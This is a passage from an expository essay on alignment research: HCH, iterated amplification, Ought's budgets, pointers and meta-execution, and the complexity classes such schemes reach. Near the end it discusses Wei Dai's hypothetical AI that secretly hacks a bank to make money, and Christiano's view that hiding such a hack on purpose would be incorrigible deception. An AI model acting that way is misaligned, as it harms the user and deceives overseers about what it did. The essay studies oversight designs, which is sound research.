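Repeated amplification also converges to a single fixed point from every starting point if, for every question and every possible set of helpers, H asks fewer than m subquestions on average, where m is a constant below 1. This condition needs no measure of size. Let the distance d between two answerers, X and Y, be the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of answers to the same question. Run H twice with the same chance events, once with each answerer. The randomness in X and Y can be matched so that they disagree on any one subquestion with probability at most d. The two runs are identical until the first disagreement, so they end differently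 with probability at most m × d. Each round of amplification thus shrinks the distance between any two answerers by at least the factor m, and convergence follows from Banach's contraction theorem. With m = 0.8, the influence of the starting point falls below 1% after 21 rounds.

Aldous and Bandyopadhyay give a slightly weaker condition for trees in which everyone draws their number of subquestions from the same distribution. An average of exactly 1 is also enough if the number varies, because the tree is then finite with probability 1 and ends before the starting answers can have any influence. Copying and reversing don't meet this condition, because they always ask exactly one subquestion. Their tree is a single chain, and Aldous and Bandyopadhyay point out that the equation then describes the stationary distributions of a Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends only on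 the present one. "Ergodicity" is a standard term for Markov chains, but it is less clear what it should mean for a tree that branches.

One of their examples has branching and randomness and still fails to forget its start. Everyone puts the question to three copies and takes the majority view, but reports the opposite with a small probability ε. The probability of "yes" goes from p to

ε + (1 − 2ε)(3p² − 2p³).

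With ε = 5%, this recursion has three fixed points, at about 5.9%, 50% and 94.1%. Amplification settles at 5.9% if the initial helpers say "no" and at 94.1% if they say "yes", though nobody in either tree has looked at any evidence. If people misreport more than one time in six, only the 50% fixed point remains. Christiano's assumptions therefore have to ensure that the original question's answer comes from work done inside the tree, and some randomness in H is not enough for that.

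The condition on averages does ensure this, but it keeps the average tree so small that it is nearly useless for HCH. If everyone asks at most 0.8 subquestions on average, the average tree has at most 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 people. The multiplication example violates the condition because the person at the top always asks three questions. For trees large enough to be interesting, uniqueness has to come from questions getting smaller.

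### Predictors, learners and markets

Nobody can assemble an infinite tree of people, so Christiano also defines versions that replace the machine with something buildable:

- HCH^P, for a prediction algorithm P, is P's prediction of what a person would say after consulting HCH^P.
- max-HCH^A, for a reinforcement learner A (a system that learns to maximise a reward), is A's output when it maximises the rating of a person who has consulted max-HCH^A.
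- HCH^market is a market's prediction of what a person will say after consulting that same prediction.

In HCH^P, P predicts a person who consults P, including its errors and gaps. To predict HCH, P would instead have to predict a person who consults perfect copies of themselves. This difference matters for training, because a researcher can have a person consult P, record the person's reply and correct P accordingly, but nobody can observe what HCH would have said. Christiano expects HCH^P to make worse predictions but to be easier to implement.

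In a comment on the post, Rafael Harth describes HCH^P as the limit of an infinite series of training runs. The first run teaches P to predict the person working alone, and each later run builds on the one before. Even HCH^P is therefore an ideal that training can only approach. Hubinger notes that reaching HCH proper would also require a perfect predictor for all possible inputs, trained with infinite data and an infinitely large model.

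max-HCH^A has a different limit. Hubinger works out the corresponding tree for training on approval. People in it alternate with models, and each model tries to win the approval of the person one level below it, so the tree no longer consists only of people whose reasoning one might trust. The models could propose ideas that no person would have thought of, and they could also propose bad ideas that sound convincing. HCH returns as the limit if the approval score measures how close the model's answer comes to what the person would have said before seeing it. By then, though, the learner is back to imitating and has lost the freedom that made it attractive.

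Christiano hopes for systems that reflect the person's considered judgement and are as capable as the predictor, learner or market inside them, which is by definition the most capable they can be. He guesses that max-HCH^A can probably match its learner, but that the other two systems probably can't match their predictor and market. A more guarded person makes any of these systems safer but less capable, and it is an open question whether a prudent person can get both safety and capability.

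### Limits on depth and on calls

The simplest finite version of HCH stops unrolling after n rounds. It needs no fixed-point theorem, because the people at the bottom get "nil" for every subquestion. cousin_it asked what a tree of ten levels could do if each person had one day and ten queries. Such a tree contains 1,111,111,111 people and about three million years of work. Christiano answered that it could do something "in the ballpark" of getting from no calculus to general relativity, at least if people may also pass pointers (as in strong HCH), though he added that most people are less optimistic. cousin_it was sceptical, since a day isn't enough to become fluent in calculus.

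A depth limit guarantees that a recursion ends, but does little on its own to control the cost. *λ_A* (2026), a formal language for describing AI agents, includes a recursion operator that can unfold at most n times, and a theorem that the total cost is at most n times the price of the most expensive call. Twenty steps at no more than $0.01 each therefore cost at most $0.20. The theorem holds because each step makes only one call. If each step made three, as in the multiplication, a recursion twenty levels deep would take 1.74 billion calls and cost $17 million.

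Limiting what each person sees does not help with this either. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) treats context length, recursion depth and the total number of calls as separate resources. In one of its constructions, the depth can grow exponentially with the context length, and the number of calls exponentially with the depth. A context of 20 units could then allow a million levels, and if everyone asks two subquestions, the number of calls would have about 300,000 digits.

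Ought therefore limits the number of calls to H directly, writing f(x, n) for a procedure that works on task x with at most n calls. In one such procedure, which has no tree, the first person writes a partial answer, the second improves it, and so on, with each person told how many calls remain. In the recursive procedure, each person can hand subquestions to others, up to a global limit of n calls, and HCH is the case where n has no bound. Ought wants a guarantee that for any task and any achievable quality, some finite amount of computation is enough. Stating that guarantee requires defining f for every finite n.

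### Budgets handed down and returned

Ought gives each workspace a budget to enforce a global limit without a central counter. An asker decides how much of their budget a subquestion may use. The answer comes back with a record of how much the subquestion used, and only this amount is deducted. Christiano's code follows the same scheme and counts sending a message or looking at a piece of data as one operation. Someone who runs out must reply at once, though the reply may be a request for more budget with an explanation.

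Take the multiplication again, with a budget of 12 and an allowance of 6 for each subquestion:

| Subquestion | Sending | Helper spends | Left of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 × 5019 | 1 | 1, on asking for 3 × 5019 | 10 |
| 50 × 5019 | 1 | 1, on asking for 5 × 5019 | 8 |
| 1,505,700 + 250,950 + 5,019 | 1 | 1, on asking for the sum of the first two | 6 |

The person replies 1,761,669 with 6 operations to spare. If helpers did not return unused operations, the first question would use 7 and leave 5. Sending the second would take 1, and an allowance of 4 for its helper, already less than planned, would use up the rest. The person would then be unable to ask for the sum.

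Every subquestion in the tree uses one operation and nobody can create more, so a budget of B allows at most B subquestions, however people divide it. A billion operations are slightly too few for the ten-level tree. The budget also provides a measure of size, which most questions lack. If it counts as part of the question, every subquestion is smaller than its parent, because its budget is at least one operation smaller. By the earlier argument, H then has exactly one fixed point, and the recursion always ends.

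Under a budget, the person who copies the answer passes the question down until a helper has no budget left. That helper's reply, such as "I don't know", is copied back to the top, so copying alone no longer makes the universal answer correct. For the person who reverses the answer, each budget gives a single correct answer, but that answer alternates as the budget grows. If they say "no" with a budget of 0, they say "yes" with a budget of 1 and "no" with a budget of 2. A guarantee like Ought's therefore needs a condition on H as well as a budget.

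People must also set a subquestion's budget before they know how hard it is. In a version where workspaces stay open for later improvement, Ought would give a subquestion a small share of the budget and increase it later, so that the helper can revise the first answer. Someone still has to decide when a further increase is no longer useful. Guha, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) argue in *State Representation and Termination for Recursive Reasoning Systems* that fixed limits are poor guides to this decision. A set number of steps is too many for easy problems and too few for hard ones, and a token budget measures how much computation further reasoning uses, which is little indication of how useful that reasoning would be.

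Guha and colleagues propose an alternative for systems that alternate between reading evidence and tidying up what they have. At each step, the system compares the result of reading the next piece of evidence and then tidying up with the result of doing these in the opposite order. It stops when the two results have been nearly the same for several steps. Someone estimating construction costs would stop reading about past projects once it made little difference whether they wrote their summary before or after reading about the next one. Guha and colleagues assume that the tidying step is a contraction, which has to be checked for each system, and they caution that agreement between the two orders doesn't show that the answer is right. A tree of people who copy each other's answers would pass any such test, since its reply stays the same from one round to the next, even when that reply is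 "nil".

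## Passing large data and running dialogues: messages, pointers and agents

A budget limits how many questions people may ask, but each question still has to fit into a workspace. Suppose the task is to sort a list of a million elements. At one element per second, the person at the top would need more than eleven days just to read the question, but H has only fifteen minutes. Delegating doesn't help, because asking someone else to sort the first half would mean writing out half a million elements. Ought uses this task to show that if people pass on everything as plain text, the system can only handle data that one person can read.

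A *pointer* is a short label that lets a person pass on a piece of data without opening it. In Ought's notation, the asker hides part of a question behind a pointer by putting that part in square brackets. If H asks "What is [300] * [5019]?", the helper sees "What is #1 * #2?" The helper can look at either number, or pass one on unopened, for example by asking someone else whether #1 equals 1.

### Messages and actions

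A *message* is text that can contain pointers to other messages, which can contain further pointers, so one line can represent data of any size. In one of Ought's examples, H gets the request "Summarize the book #1". Opening #1 reveals the first sentence and a pointer to the rest. Opening that pointer reveals the second sentence and another pointer, and so on.

Christiano's design gives H four actions. H can view the message behind a pointer, spawn a new agent, send a message to an agent and read the answer, or reply. Written as types, this comes to:

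```
Message   = text with zero or more Pointers in it
Pointer   = label of a Message | label of an Agent
Workspace = Message × List(Action × Message)
Action    = View(Pointer) | Spawn | Send(Pointer, Message) | Reply(Message)
H : Workspace → Δ(Action)
```

Spawn followed by Send now replaces the earlier action Ask(q). The list in the workspace pairs each action with the message that came back, which after Spawn is a pointer to the new agent. H's input contains the labels but not the data behind them, and the program around H keeps track of what each label stands for. The workspace can therefore stay small however large the data get.

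With pointers, H can sort the list. Suppose it arrives as a message with pointers to its two halves, each split the same way, down to single elements. H asks one helper to sort #1 and another to sort #2, gets two pointers back, and asks a third helper to merge the lists they point to. Merging means repeatedly comparing the first remaining elements of the two lists. It takes twenty levels of halving to reach single elements, and the whole sort takes fewer than 20 million comparisons. This is a lot of work for a simple task, but nobody has to see more than a few elements.

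### Reusing an action for unopened data

If H chose an action without opening a pointer, the choice can't have depended on the data behind it. A system that stores H's actions, as Patchwork does, can therefore repeat the action for any data that might be there. Ought illustrates this with the question "What is the length of list #1?" H needs only six decisions:

| What H has learned so far | H's action |
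|---|---|
| Nothing | Ask: Is #1 empty? |
| #1 is empty | Reply: 0 |
| #1 is not empty | Ask: What is the remainder of list #1? |
| The remainder is #2 | Ask: What is the length of list #2? |
| The length of #2 is #3 | Ask: What is 1 + #3? |
| The sum is #4 | Reply: #4 |

Each workspace numbers its own pointers, so a helper asked for the length of #2 sees that list as #1 and faces the same six situations. A person who works through a one-element list meets all six, five for the list itself and a sixth for its empty remainder. From then on, the system can make these decisions without a person. For a list of a million elements, it repeats stored actions 5,000,002 times.

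The helpers who answer the smaller questions do have to open pointers, so the form of the data matters. If every non-empty list reads "a list with first element #2 and remaining elements #3", all such lists look alike when opened, and the stored actions still apply. But a helper who opens a pointer to a number to add 1 could find any of a million numbers, and each would be a new situation. If numbers are instead stored as chains of digits, starting from the last, the helper only has to know what to do with ten digits and a carry. Ought suggests that a program might learn when to hide values behind pointers.

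In a later progress report, Ought describes how Elkins used Affable to build an evaluator for the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language in which every value is a function. Elkins asked what two short expressions evaluate to. The first applied the identity function, which returns its input unchanged, to itself. The second passed two identity functions to a function that returns the first of its two inputs. The actions stored from these two questions were enough to evaluate every other expression, including ones that run forever. Elkins confirmed this by reading the stored actions as program code.

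The lambda calculus is an ideal case for reusing answers because its rules depend only on the form of an expression. Comparing two risks of a transit design offers less chance for reuse, since a person must look at both risks and the answer applies only to them. Reuse also repeats mistakes. If H once replies that an empty list has length 1, the system will overstate the length of every list by one.

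### Conversations with agents

Pointers to agents let an asker continue a conversation. In the earlier example, an asker wanted to know the size of a football field and the helper assumed American football. In Ought's version, the asker spawns an agent, @1, that has not received any messages. When the asker sends it the question, the asker receives the answer and a pointer, @2, to the agent as it is after this exchange. The asker can then send "What about a soccer field?" to @2 and get the figure for soccer. The same message would make little sense to @1, which has no record of the first question. Both pointers remain usable, so the asker can later send @2 a different follow-up, and the soccer question will not affect the answer.

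Messages can include agents as well as data. In another of Ought's examples, H asks one agent to have two others debate a question and to return a list of their arguments.

X is a program, so its state is easy to copy and resume, but a person can't return to an earlier state of mind. Ought therefore uses the workspace in place of the agent's state. Different workers may answer different messages to the same pointer after reading the workspace, so a follow-up message is in effect a new question with the earlier conversation attached. Because the workspace now holds more than one question and reply, Ought suggests treating it as a running sequence of what the agent observed and did.

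HCH with such messages is called *strong HCH*, while in *weak HCH* the copies exchange only plain text. Hubinger's *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020) defines the strong version through pointers to arbitrary amounts of text, which greatly extend what the system can compute in principle. Ought associates strong HCH mainly with dialogue between agents. The literature can be confusing because "HCH" alone has usually meant the strong form, although Christiano's original description mentions no pointers.

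### Why messages never change

In Christiano's design, messages and agents are *immutable*, meaning nobody can alter them once they are created. If H asks for a sorted version of a list, the reply contains a pointer to a new list, and the old pointer still leads to the unsorted one. Programmers call this style *functional*.

Christiano's reason is that he saw no simple standard for what H should try to do when data can be changed, though he invited others to propose one. Suppose two helpers work from the same table of past construction costs. One is estimating a typical cost and deletes an extreme case, while the other is looking for the worst overrun on record. The first helper can't see the second's work, so it can't tell whether the deletion helps. Ordinary programs that change shared data rely on agreements about who may change what, and these agreements differ from program to program.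 H would have to know from the beginning agreements that suit every task the system might face. If helpers can only reply, the only agreement they need is to give an accurate and helpful answer. The first helper returns a pointer to a new table without the extreme case, and the asker decides what to use it for.

A conversation with a real user doesn't fit this model, since nobody can take back a message and try another. Ought offers two ways to deal with this. In the first, the user is represented by a special pointer that H cannot copy. Sending a message uses up the pointer, and the user's answer comes with a new one, so only one person at a time can talk to the user. In the second, the system gets a pointer to the transcript and is asked what to tell the user next. It returns a message and never talks to the user directly. When the user answers, the program reruns the whole computation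 with the longer transcript. A web page that rarely changes needs neither method, because H can treat it like any other data.

### Meta-execution

Pointers allow H to avoid looking at something, but H still reads whatever text the asker left outside the brackets. If the original question comes from a stranger, that text could be very long, or its author could have written it to manipulate the reader. Christiano's *meta-execution* puts even the original question behind a pointer. It works as follows:

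1. The program creates the message "What should an agent in state #1 do after receiving input #2?" The state is whatever the agent remembers, and the input is what has just arrived, such as a user's question. Both are trees of messages that may go down to single letters.
2. It spawns a copy of H, who sees only this message and its two pointers.
3. H views parts of the tree, spawns agents and sends them messages, until H can reply with a message describing what the agent should do.
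4. The program turns this message into an output and a new state, using the yes/no questions described earlier to extract the exact characters of the output.
5. When the next input arrives, the program starts again with the new state.

Suppose the input is "What is 300 × 5019?" and H asks a helper what kind of request #2 contains. The helper, who may have delegated the reading too, replies "a request to multiply #3 by #4". H asks whether #3 is a single digit followed by zeros and learns that it is the digit #5 followed by the zeros #6. H then replies that the agent should ask for the product of #5 and #4 and put #6 at the end. H chose a sensible step without seeing either number, and the same stored actions would work for 70 × 812.

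Ought describes the structure in terms of a mechanism M that calls H for every action. The ordinary system is M(H). Meta-execution replaces H with another copy of the mechanism, which gives M(M(H)). Each action in the outer system, such as asking a subquestion, now comes from a tree of questions in the inner one. If each of the four decisions in multiplying 351 by 5019 took thirty inner calls, H would act 120 times instead of four.

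In a question on the forum LessWrong, Liam Donovan guessed that HCH with pointers provides the capability and the extra level of indirection provides the security. Ought's account supports the guess about security. If reading the whole context would cause H to malfunction, copies of H may be able to analyse it in harmless pieces. Ought adds that any action H chooses without examining the whole context applies to many contexts, so the system can reuse more of what people do. How much security the indirection provides depends on whether the pieces are harmless and whether people can still do the task when they see only pieces.

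### Inspecting and revising a computation

A computation can go wrong even when everyone in the tree acts sensibly on what they see. To help people notice this, Ought proposes a *reflect* command, which turns the whole tree of workspaces into data and returns a pointer to it. H can then ask helpers how much budget the computation used on each kind of operation, or whether any part of it searched through more than a million options. Unlike meta-execution, in which people plan each action carefully before it happens, reflection lets them examine a computation afterwards.

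If the data also include the workspaces above H's own, reflection can replace some communication. A helper who doesn't know whether the asker wants square metres or acres could have someone examine the asker's workspace to find out which would be more useful. The reply would then depend on who asked as well as on the question, so the system couldn't safely reuse it for an identical question elsewhere.

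Reflection may be hardest for large computations, where people need it most. Each person can view only a small part of one, so understanding it is itself a hard problem that people must solve in pieces. Ought suspects that the difficulty is circular, because a system that could reason about large computations could use this ability to fix its other weaknesses, but might have to fix those weaknesses first.

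Another way to deal with mistakes is to let people correct them later. In the schemes so far, a workspace closes when H replies, and if the person at the top chooses a bad decomposition, the final answer will be wrong. Ought considers workspaces that stay open and begin with a null answer such as "I don't know". A person sees one workspace at a time and either makes a small improvement or passes. If they change an answer, the program marks the workspace that used it as *stale*, meaning somebody should look at it again. If they reword a subquestion, the program marks the helper's workspace as stale.

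This brings back changeable data, but changes travel only between a question and its subquestions, and someone gets the chance to respond to each one. But people do lose track of history. In one of Ought's examples, H wants to know how many dimes would fill a bathtub and keeps results in labelled slots. One slot contains the volume of a dime until H overwrites it with the results of trying five approaches. The next worker sees only the newer version and can't tell that anyone looked up the volume. Ought thinks this may not matter if each person makes only one change.

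Something other than H must also decide which workspace to improve next, because H only ever sees one. Ought thinks that going through all the workspaces in turn might be enough to reach a good answer eventually, but the order could matter a lot for efficiency. When Ought ran experiments with several people at once, human managers found scheduling harder than expected, and an automatic scheduler took over. In the long run, Ought would rather have the system itself work out which workspace to show to which user.

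### How much one person should see

Christiano wants people to see only small messages so that nobody reads an argument that could turn them against the group. He hopes a group can then safely handle an input that would be dangerous for any one member to read. This works only if questions get simpler as people split them, and *Universality and security amplification* proposes a way to measure whether they do.

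Imagine that a well-meaning person generates questions at random using a mixture of strategies. Let µ(Q) be the probability that the result is Q, and define the complexity of Q as k(Q) = −log µ(Q), so that unlikely questions are complex. Half the time, the person uses one particular strategy, which is to generate a random question, start answering it, and pick one of the N subquestions that come up. The probability of a subquestion Q′ is then at least

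(1/2N) × (µ(Q₁) + µ(Q₂) + …),

where Q₁, Q₂ and so on are the questions that lead to Q′. For example, "When did [a] happen?" could come from asking whether some event helped to cause the Great Depression, or whether it was a consequence of the Spanish flu. If none of these parent questions accounts for more than 1/(2N) of the sum, Q′ is at least as likely as each of them, and therefore no more complex. With N = 16, the limit is 1/32, so a subquestion has to leave out about five bits of information about its parent. Hiding the event behind a pointer is one way to do this.

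Suppose people can keep splitting questions until the pieces have some complexity k⁰, and the simplest attack on one person has a higher complexity, kᴬ. Then a group of them can break any dangerous input into pieces too simple to contain an attack. A group made of such groups should be even harder to attack. Christiano doesn't think the definition of complexity used in this argument is the right one, and expects someone to find a better one.

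The argument also covers only attacks on individuals. Christiano points out that harmless steps can add up to something harmful. If one person asks "What does the user want?" and another asks which behaviour is best according to the answer, the system may pursue a mistaken description of the user's values regardless of what the user would say about it. In a later discussion, Christiano recommended asking what to do given that the answer is the *best guess* about the user's values, because that leaves room to check with the user.

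William Saunders's *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018) distinguishes two versions of H that readers of Christiano's posts tend to confuse. A *high-bandwidth* overseer has between fifteen minutes and a day and can read as much of the input as that time allows. A *low-bandwidth* overseer, which Christiano's security argument requires, can only process inputs from a limited set. Saunders translates Christiano's range of 10⁸ to 10³⁰ inputs into 10 to 38 words of ordinary English, or 6 to 24 pixels of a coarse greyscale image.

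Saunders concludes that, since a lookup table could replace a low-bandwidth overseer, anyone who doubts that copies of such a table could do a task should also doubt that low-bandwidth overseers could. The hope that an AI will learn to reason from sensible people therefore applies only to high-bandwidth overseers. With small messages, people must first work out explicitly how to reason, and the AI then learns that reasoning. Researchers must work out in advance how to decompose tasks safely or deal with hard philosophical questions, which a high-bandwidth overseer might have managed with good judgement.

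Christiano is more optimistic, partly because of a game about recognising images. Two debaters try to convince a judge who can't see the picture. One might claim that it shows a cat because it has pointy ears, then support this by claiming that two lines meeting at a 60-degree angle separate the left ear from the background. The claims become simpler until the debaters disagree about a single pixel, which the judge may look at. After three rounds, Christiano believed that the honest debater can win quite easily, and that amplification could classify images by following the same tree of claims from the pixels upwards. So people can sometimes rebuild a skill that they normally use without thinking. But three informal rounds are little evidence, and the debaters have already seen the whole picture when they choose their claims.

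### The translation objection

Wei Dai, a frequent critic of Christiano's proposals, came up with the example of the translator who needs to read whole sentences. Dai imagined an overseer who translates better than the best machine. The only way Dai could see for copies of this person to match the machine using small messages was to carry out its calculations by hand, each doing the job of a transistor. Their knowledge of the two languages would then be useless.

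Christiano replied that they could instead translate the source text into a representation of its meaning, and then translate that into the target text. Dai asked for an example and supplied a sentence about the undisciplined children in a class, some of whom "couldn't sit still for more than a few seconds at a time." In Christiano's sketch, H goes through every way of cutting the sentence in two. For each cut, H asks what each part could mean and how plausible each combination of meanings is. The helpers do the same with the parts. Each meaning is a message containing pointers, such as "a noun phrase whose use implies #1 and that refers to #2".

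If everyone asked about both parts of every possible cut of the twenty-word sentence, down to single words, the tree would contain 3¹⁹ questions about phrases, or about 1.2 billion. Christiano conceded that working through the whole tree would be exponentially slow. Storing answers would help a great deal because most of these questions are repeats, since the sentence has only 210 different stretches of consecutive words. The quality of the answers is a bigger worry than speed. Dai had a second reading of the sentence in mind, and Christiano thought the system would have to go much deeper to find it, perhaps by searching a large database for similar phrases.

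Dai also saw a problem for training. Machines can learn to translate from pairs of sentences, but translating by way of explicit meanings requires applying linguistics, and no machine had learned to translate that way. Christiano accepted this as a general restriction on iterated amplification. If the method has to pass through an ability that X can't learn, it will not reach the abilities that come after it.

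In *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018), Dai extends the objection from translation to corrigibility, which is supposed to make the system safe and here means roughly being helpful to users and keeping them in control. When people break down a request, they rely on a sense of what the user probably means and would object to, which they can explain no better than translators can explain theirs. If they see only fragments, they will miss ambiguities and take requests too literally. Christiano would let the system learn what it lacks from outside sources, including human experts. Dai replies that the system would then face the same choice about how much to show the experts. Large pieces may corrupt them, so that the system learns from corrupted answers, while small pieces won't get it all the information it needs.

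Dai's example is an AI that, when asked to make money, secretly hacks into a bank because it doesn't know that its user would consider this wrong. Christiano regards this as incompetent but not incorrigible. The AI would be incorrigible if it hid the hack *because* it expected the user to object. Christiano thinks a system can reliably avoid such deliberate deception even if its understanding of people is limited, and that misunderstandings on the scale of the bank hack are avoidable and recoverable. Dai later acknowledged misunderstanding what Christiano meant by corrigibility. The narrower meaning makes Christiano's position easier to defend, but small messages are still risky, because an AI that means well can do a lot of damage if it misreads its users.

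One commenter in the thread described the general trade-off. Overseers who see more may be competent but open to corruption, while those who see little may be well-intentioned but incompetent, and nobody knows whether some amount of information in between is good enough on both counts. Christiano estimated that if amplification works at all, it is about equally likely to rest on a small set of basic questions that researchers understand explicitly or on a messier set learned from people.

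The two versions are not equally easy to test. Saunders notes that if people can't break down hard tasks even when they see a lot of information at once, they can't do it when they see only a few words at a time. If they can do it with a lot of information, it still has to be shown that they could split each of their steps into pieces small enough to be safe.

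## What recursive question answering can compute in principle

Dai and Christiano disagreed about what people can do when each of them sees only a small piece of a task. Complexity theory allows a neater question, in which an algorithm that runs in a reasonable amount of time replaces the person. The question is which problems the whole system can solve if the algorithm can consult copies of itself any number of times.

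### Four classes of problems

Theorists sort problems by how the work grows with n, the length of the input. Four classes matter most here:

- **P** contains the problems that a program can solve in a polynomial number of steps, such as n² or 5n³. Sorting and multiplication are in P.
- **PSPACE** contains the problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. It may take exponentially many steps, such as 2ⁿ, because it can overwrite its memory again and again. For many board games, working out which player can force a win is among the hardest problems in PSPACE.
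- **EXP** contains the problems that a program can solve in exponentially many steps, perhaps filling an exponential amount of memory.
- **R**, the decidable problems, contains everything that a program can solve with no limit on time or memory, as long as it always stops with the right answer.

Each class contains the ones before it. Theorists believe that P, PSPACE and EXP all differ, but when *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) appeared, only P and EXP had been proved to differ.

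Hubinger's *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* uses these classes to compare training methods. A method *accesses* a class if, for every problem in the class, a person limited to polynomial time has some strategy under which every optimal model gives the right answer. A strategy that allows a second, wrong fixed point therefore doesn't count, but the person need not be able to check the answer. For iterated amplification, an optimal model M satisfies M(q) = H(q, M) for every question q, which is the fixed point X = Amp(X) again. Hubinger assumes that H can solve any problem in P and nothing harder, that the model can learn anything, and that H gets each of the model's answers in a single step.

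### Carrying the tape in the question

Hubinger's proofs have H simulate a Turing machine, the standard simple model of a computer. The machine has a tape divided into cells, a head that sits on one cell, and a finite number of internal states. At each step, a fixed list of rules determines what the machine writes, which way the head moves and which state comes next, based on the current state and the symbol under the head. The machine stops when it reaches a state that means "yes" or "no".

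Suppose a machine T solves some problem in PSPACE, and the question is whether T accepts an input x of length n. In weak HCH, where copies exchange only plain text, H can put the entire tape into the question:

```
H("Does T accept x?")
  = Ask("T on x: state s₀, head on cell 1, tape x"), then Reply(the answer)

H("T on x: state s, head on cell j, tape w")
  = apply one rule of T, which gives s′, j′ and w′
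    if s′ means yes or no:  Reply("yes") or Reply("no")
    otherwise:  Ask("T on x: state s′, head on cell j′, tape w′"),
                then Reply(the answer)
```

Hubinger starts the machine on an empty tape, which omits the input, so the version above writes x on the tape. Each copy of H applies one rule and copies out a tape of polynomial length, which takes polynomial time. The copy who sees T one step from stopping can answer from the rules alone, and each earlier copy passes that answer back until it reaches the top. The questions are well-founded because each one leaves T with fewer steps until it stops, so only one fixed point exists.

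Each copy of H in this construction asks one question, so the tree is a chain with one copy of H for each step of the machine. A tape of 100 cells with two symbols has about 10³⁰ possible contents, and the chain can be that long. Storing answers for reuse doesn't shorten the chain, because no question is asked twice unless the machine returns to an earlier configuration, and then it would loop forever.

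H can make the tree shallower with the method used to find where an item ends up after many applications of the rule σ. To learn where T will be after 2¹⁰⁰ steps, H asks where it will be after 2⁹⁹ steps, then asks where it will be 2⁹⁹ steps after that. The tree now has 101 levels but still contains about 2¹⁰¹ calls.

### One cell at a time

A machine that runs for exponentially many steps can fill an exponentially long tape, which doesn't fit into a polynomial-length question. Hubinger's post at first credited weak HCH only with PSPACE, and now points to a later proof that it reaches EXP. In that proof nobody ever writes down the tape. Each question asks about a single cell at a single time. Hubinger counts cells from the position of the head, but the strategy is easier to follow if they have fixed numbers:

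```
H("T on x: what is in cell j after t steps?")
  = if t = 0:   Reply(the symbol that starts in cell j,
                      and state s₀ if j = 1)
    otherwise:  Ask the same about cells j − 1, j and j + 1
                after t − 1 steps,
                then Reply(what T's rules make of the three answers)
```

The answer gives the symbol in the cell and, if the head is there, the machine's state. The head moves at most one cell per step, so three neighbouring cells determine what the middle one will contain one step later. One can always rewrite T so that it returns to cell 1 before stopping and then stays there. To answer the original question, H therefore computes a time by which T must have stopped and asks what cell 1 contains then. This time may be exponentially large, but it takes few digits to write; 2¹⁰⁰, for example, has 31 digits.

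Hubinger first used this strategy for another training method, market making, in which one model predicts what H will conclude and an adversary looks for arguments that would change the prediction. There H's strategy is a list of arguments to accept. For example, H accepts that the cell contains a 1 if the model predicts contents for the cells around it one step earlier that T's rules turn into a 1. H can check the rule and ask for the earlier predictions. Predictions for the start of the computation have to be right, since H knows the starting tape. Once the predictions for one step are right, the adversary can overturn any wrong prediction for the next step with an argument that H accepts.

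Asking about three cells every time is very wasteful unless the system stores answers. To find one cell after t steps, the tree needs 1 + 3 + … + 3ᵗ calls, but only (t + 1)² of the questions are different:

| Steps of T | Calls without stored answers | Calls with stored answers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 88,573 | 121 |
| 1,000 | a number with 478 digits | 1,002,001 |

For a machine that runs for 2ⁿ steps, the table of stored answers still has about 4ⁿ entries, or 10¹⁸ when n is 30. Iterated amplification is supposed to make filling such an impossibly large table unnecessary. Christiano and colleagues compare their training to dynamic programming, which solves each subproblem once and stores the result for reuse, with a neural network in place of the table. Running their decompositions directly as a recursion would have been inefficient on all five of their toy tasks. But a network is much smaller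 than the table, so it has to predict most entries from the ones it was trained on. The complexity results assume that all these predictions are correct.

### A tape made of pointers

Strong HCH, in which messages can contain pointers, removes the limit on the length of the tape. H sees the machine's state, the symbol under the head, and one pointer for each side of the tape. Suppose the question is

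"T in state s, symbol a under the head, left part #1, right part #2"

and T's rule is to write b, move right and enter state s′. H views #2, finds "symbol c, then #3", and asks

"T in state s′, symbol c under the head, left part [symbol b, then #1], right part #3".

Messages never change, so H records a change by putting a new message in front of the old tape. Each step takes H the same work whether the tape has ten cells or 10³⁰. H can therefore simulate any machine that eventually stops, and so solve every problem in R, the class of decidable problems. If H is a program and the recursion ends on every question, a computer could in principle run the whole tree, so strong HCH cannot solve any problem outside R.

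The program around H still has to store the whole tape, however long, and no real computer has unlimited memory.

### How long a message may be

The difference between weak and strong HCH depends on how the time limit for each copy of H is defined. If each copy could take time polynomial in the length of the question it receives, a copy that receives m symbols could pass on 2m. A ten-symbol question could then grow to more than ten billion symbols after thirty levels, with every copy staying within its limit. Plain text could therefore carry a tape of any length, and weak HCH would solve every decidable problem without pointers.

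The limit must therefore be polynomial in the length of the original question. Both weak strategies can stay within it, because every question repeats T and x, and each copy can work out the limit from them. In Hubinger's market-making proof, H returns an empty string whenever an input is too long.

Hubinger proves only a lower bound, that weak HCH can solve at least the problems in EXP. It can't solve more if there is a uniform limit on the length of questions and answers. Suppose H is deterministic, its questions are well-founded, and every question and answer has at most L binary digits. There are then fewer than 2^(L+1) possible questions. A program can make a table with a row for each question, run H on every row using the answers currently in the table, and repeat. Each pass settles at least one more question, one whose subquestions already have their final answers. The program therefore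 needs fewer than 2^(L+1) passes and fewer than 4^(L+1) runs of H. Since L is polynomial in n, this takes exponential time, so weak HCH solves exactly the problems in EXP.

Budgets reduce this power. With a polynomial budget, the whole tree contains polynomially many calls and solves only problems in P. Ought includes the budget in the question, so a larger budget must still be short enough to fit there. Without stored answers, simulating 2ⁿ steps cell by cell takes more than 3^(2ⁿ) calls, and a budget of that size has exponentially many digits. The EXP strategy is therefore impossible under Ought's scheme unless the system reuses answers and counts only new ones against the budget.

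Other training methods reach different classes under the same assumptions about H:

| Method | Class | What H does |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating a person | P | Solves the problem alone |
| Learning from a person's evaluations | NP | Checks a proposed solution |
| Debate | PSPACE | Judges the end of a two-player game |
| Weak HCH | EXP | Combines answers about single cells |
| Debate with cross-examination | NEXP | Also questions separate copies of the debaters |
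| Strong HCH | R | Follows pointers along a tape |

NP contains the problems whose solutions a program can check in polynomial time, and NEXP contains those whose solutions it can check in exponential time. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) explains that a model that learns by imitation reaches only P, because people have to solve a problem before they can demonstrate the solution.

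### The person as an oracle

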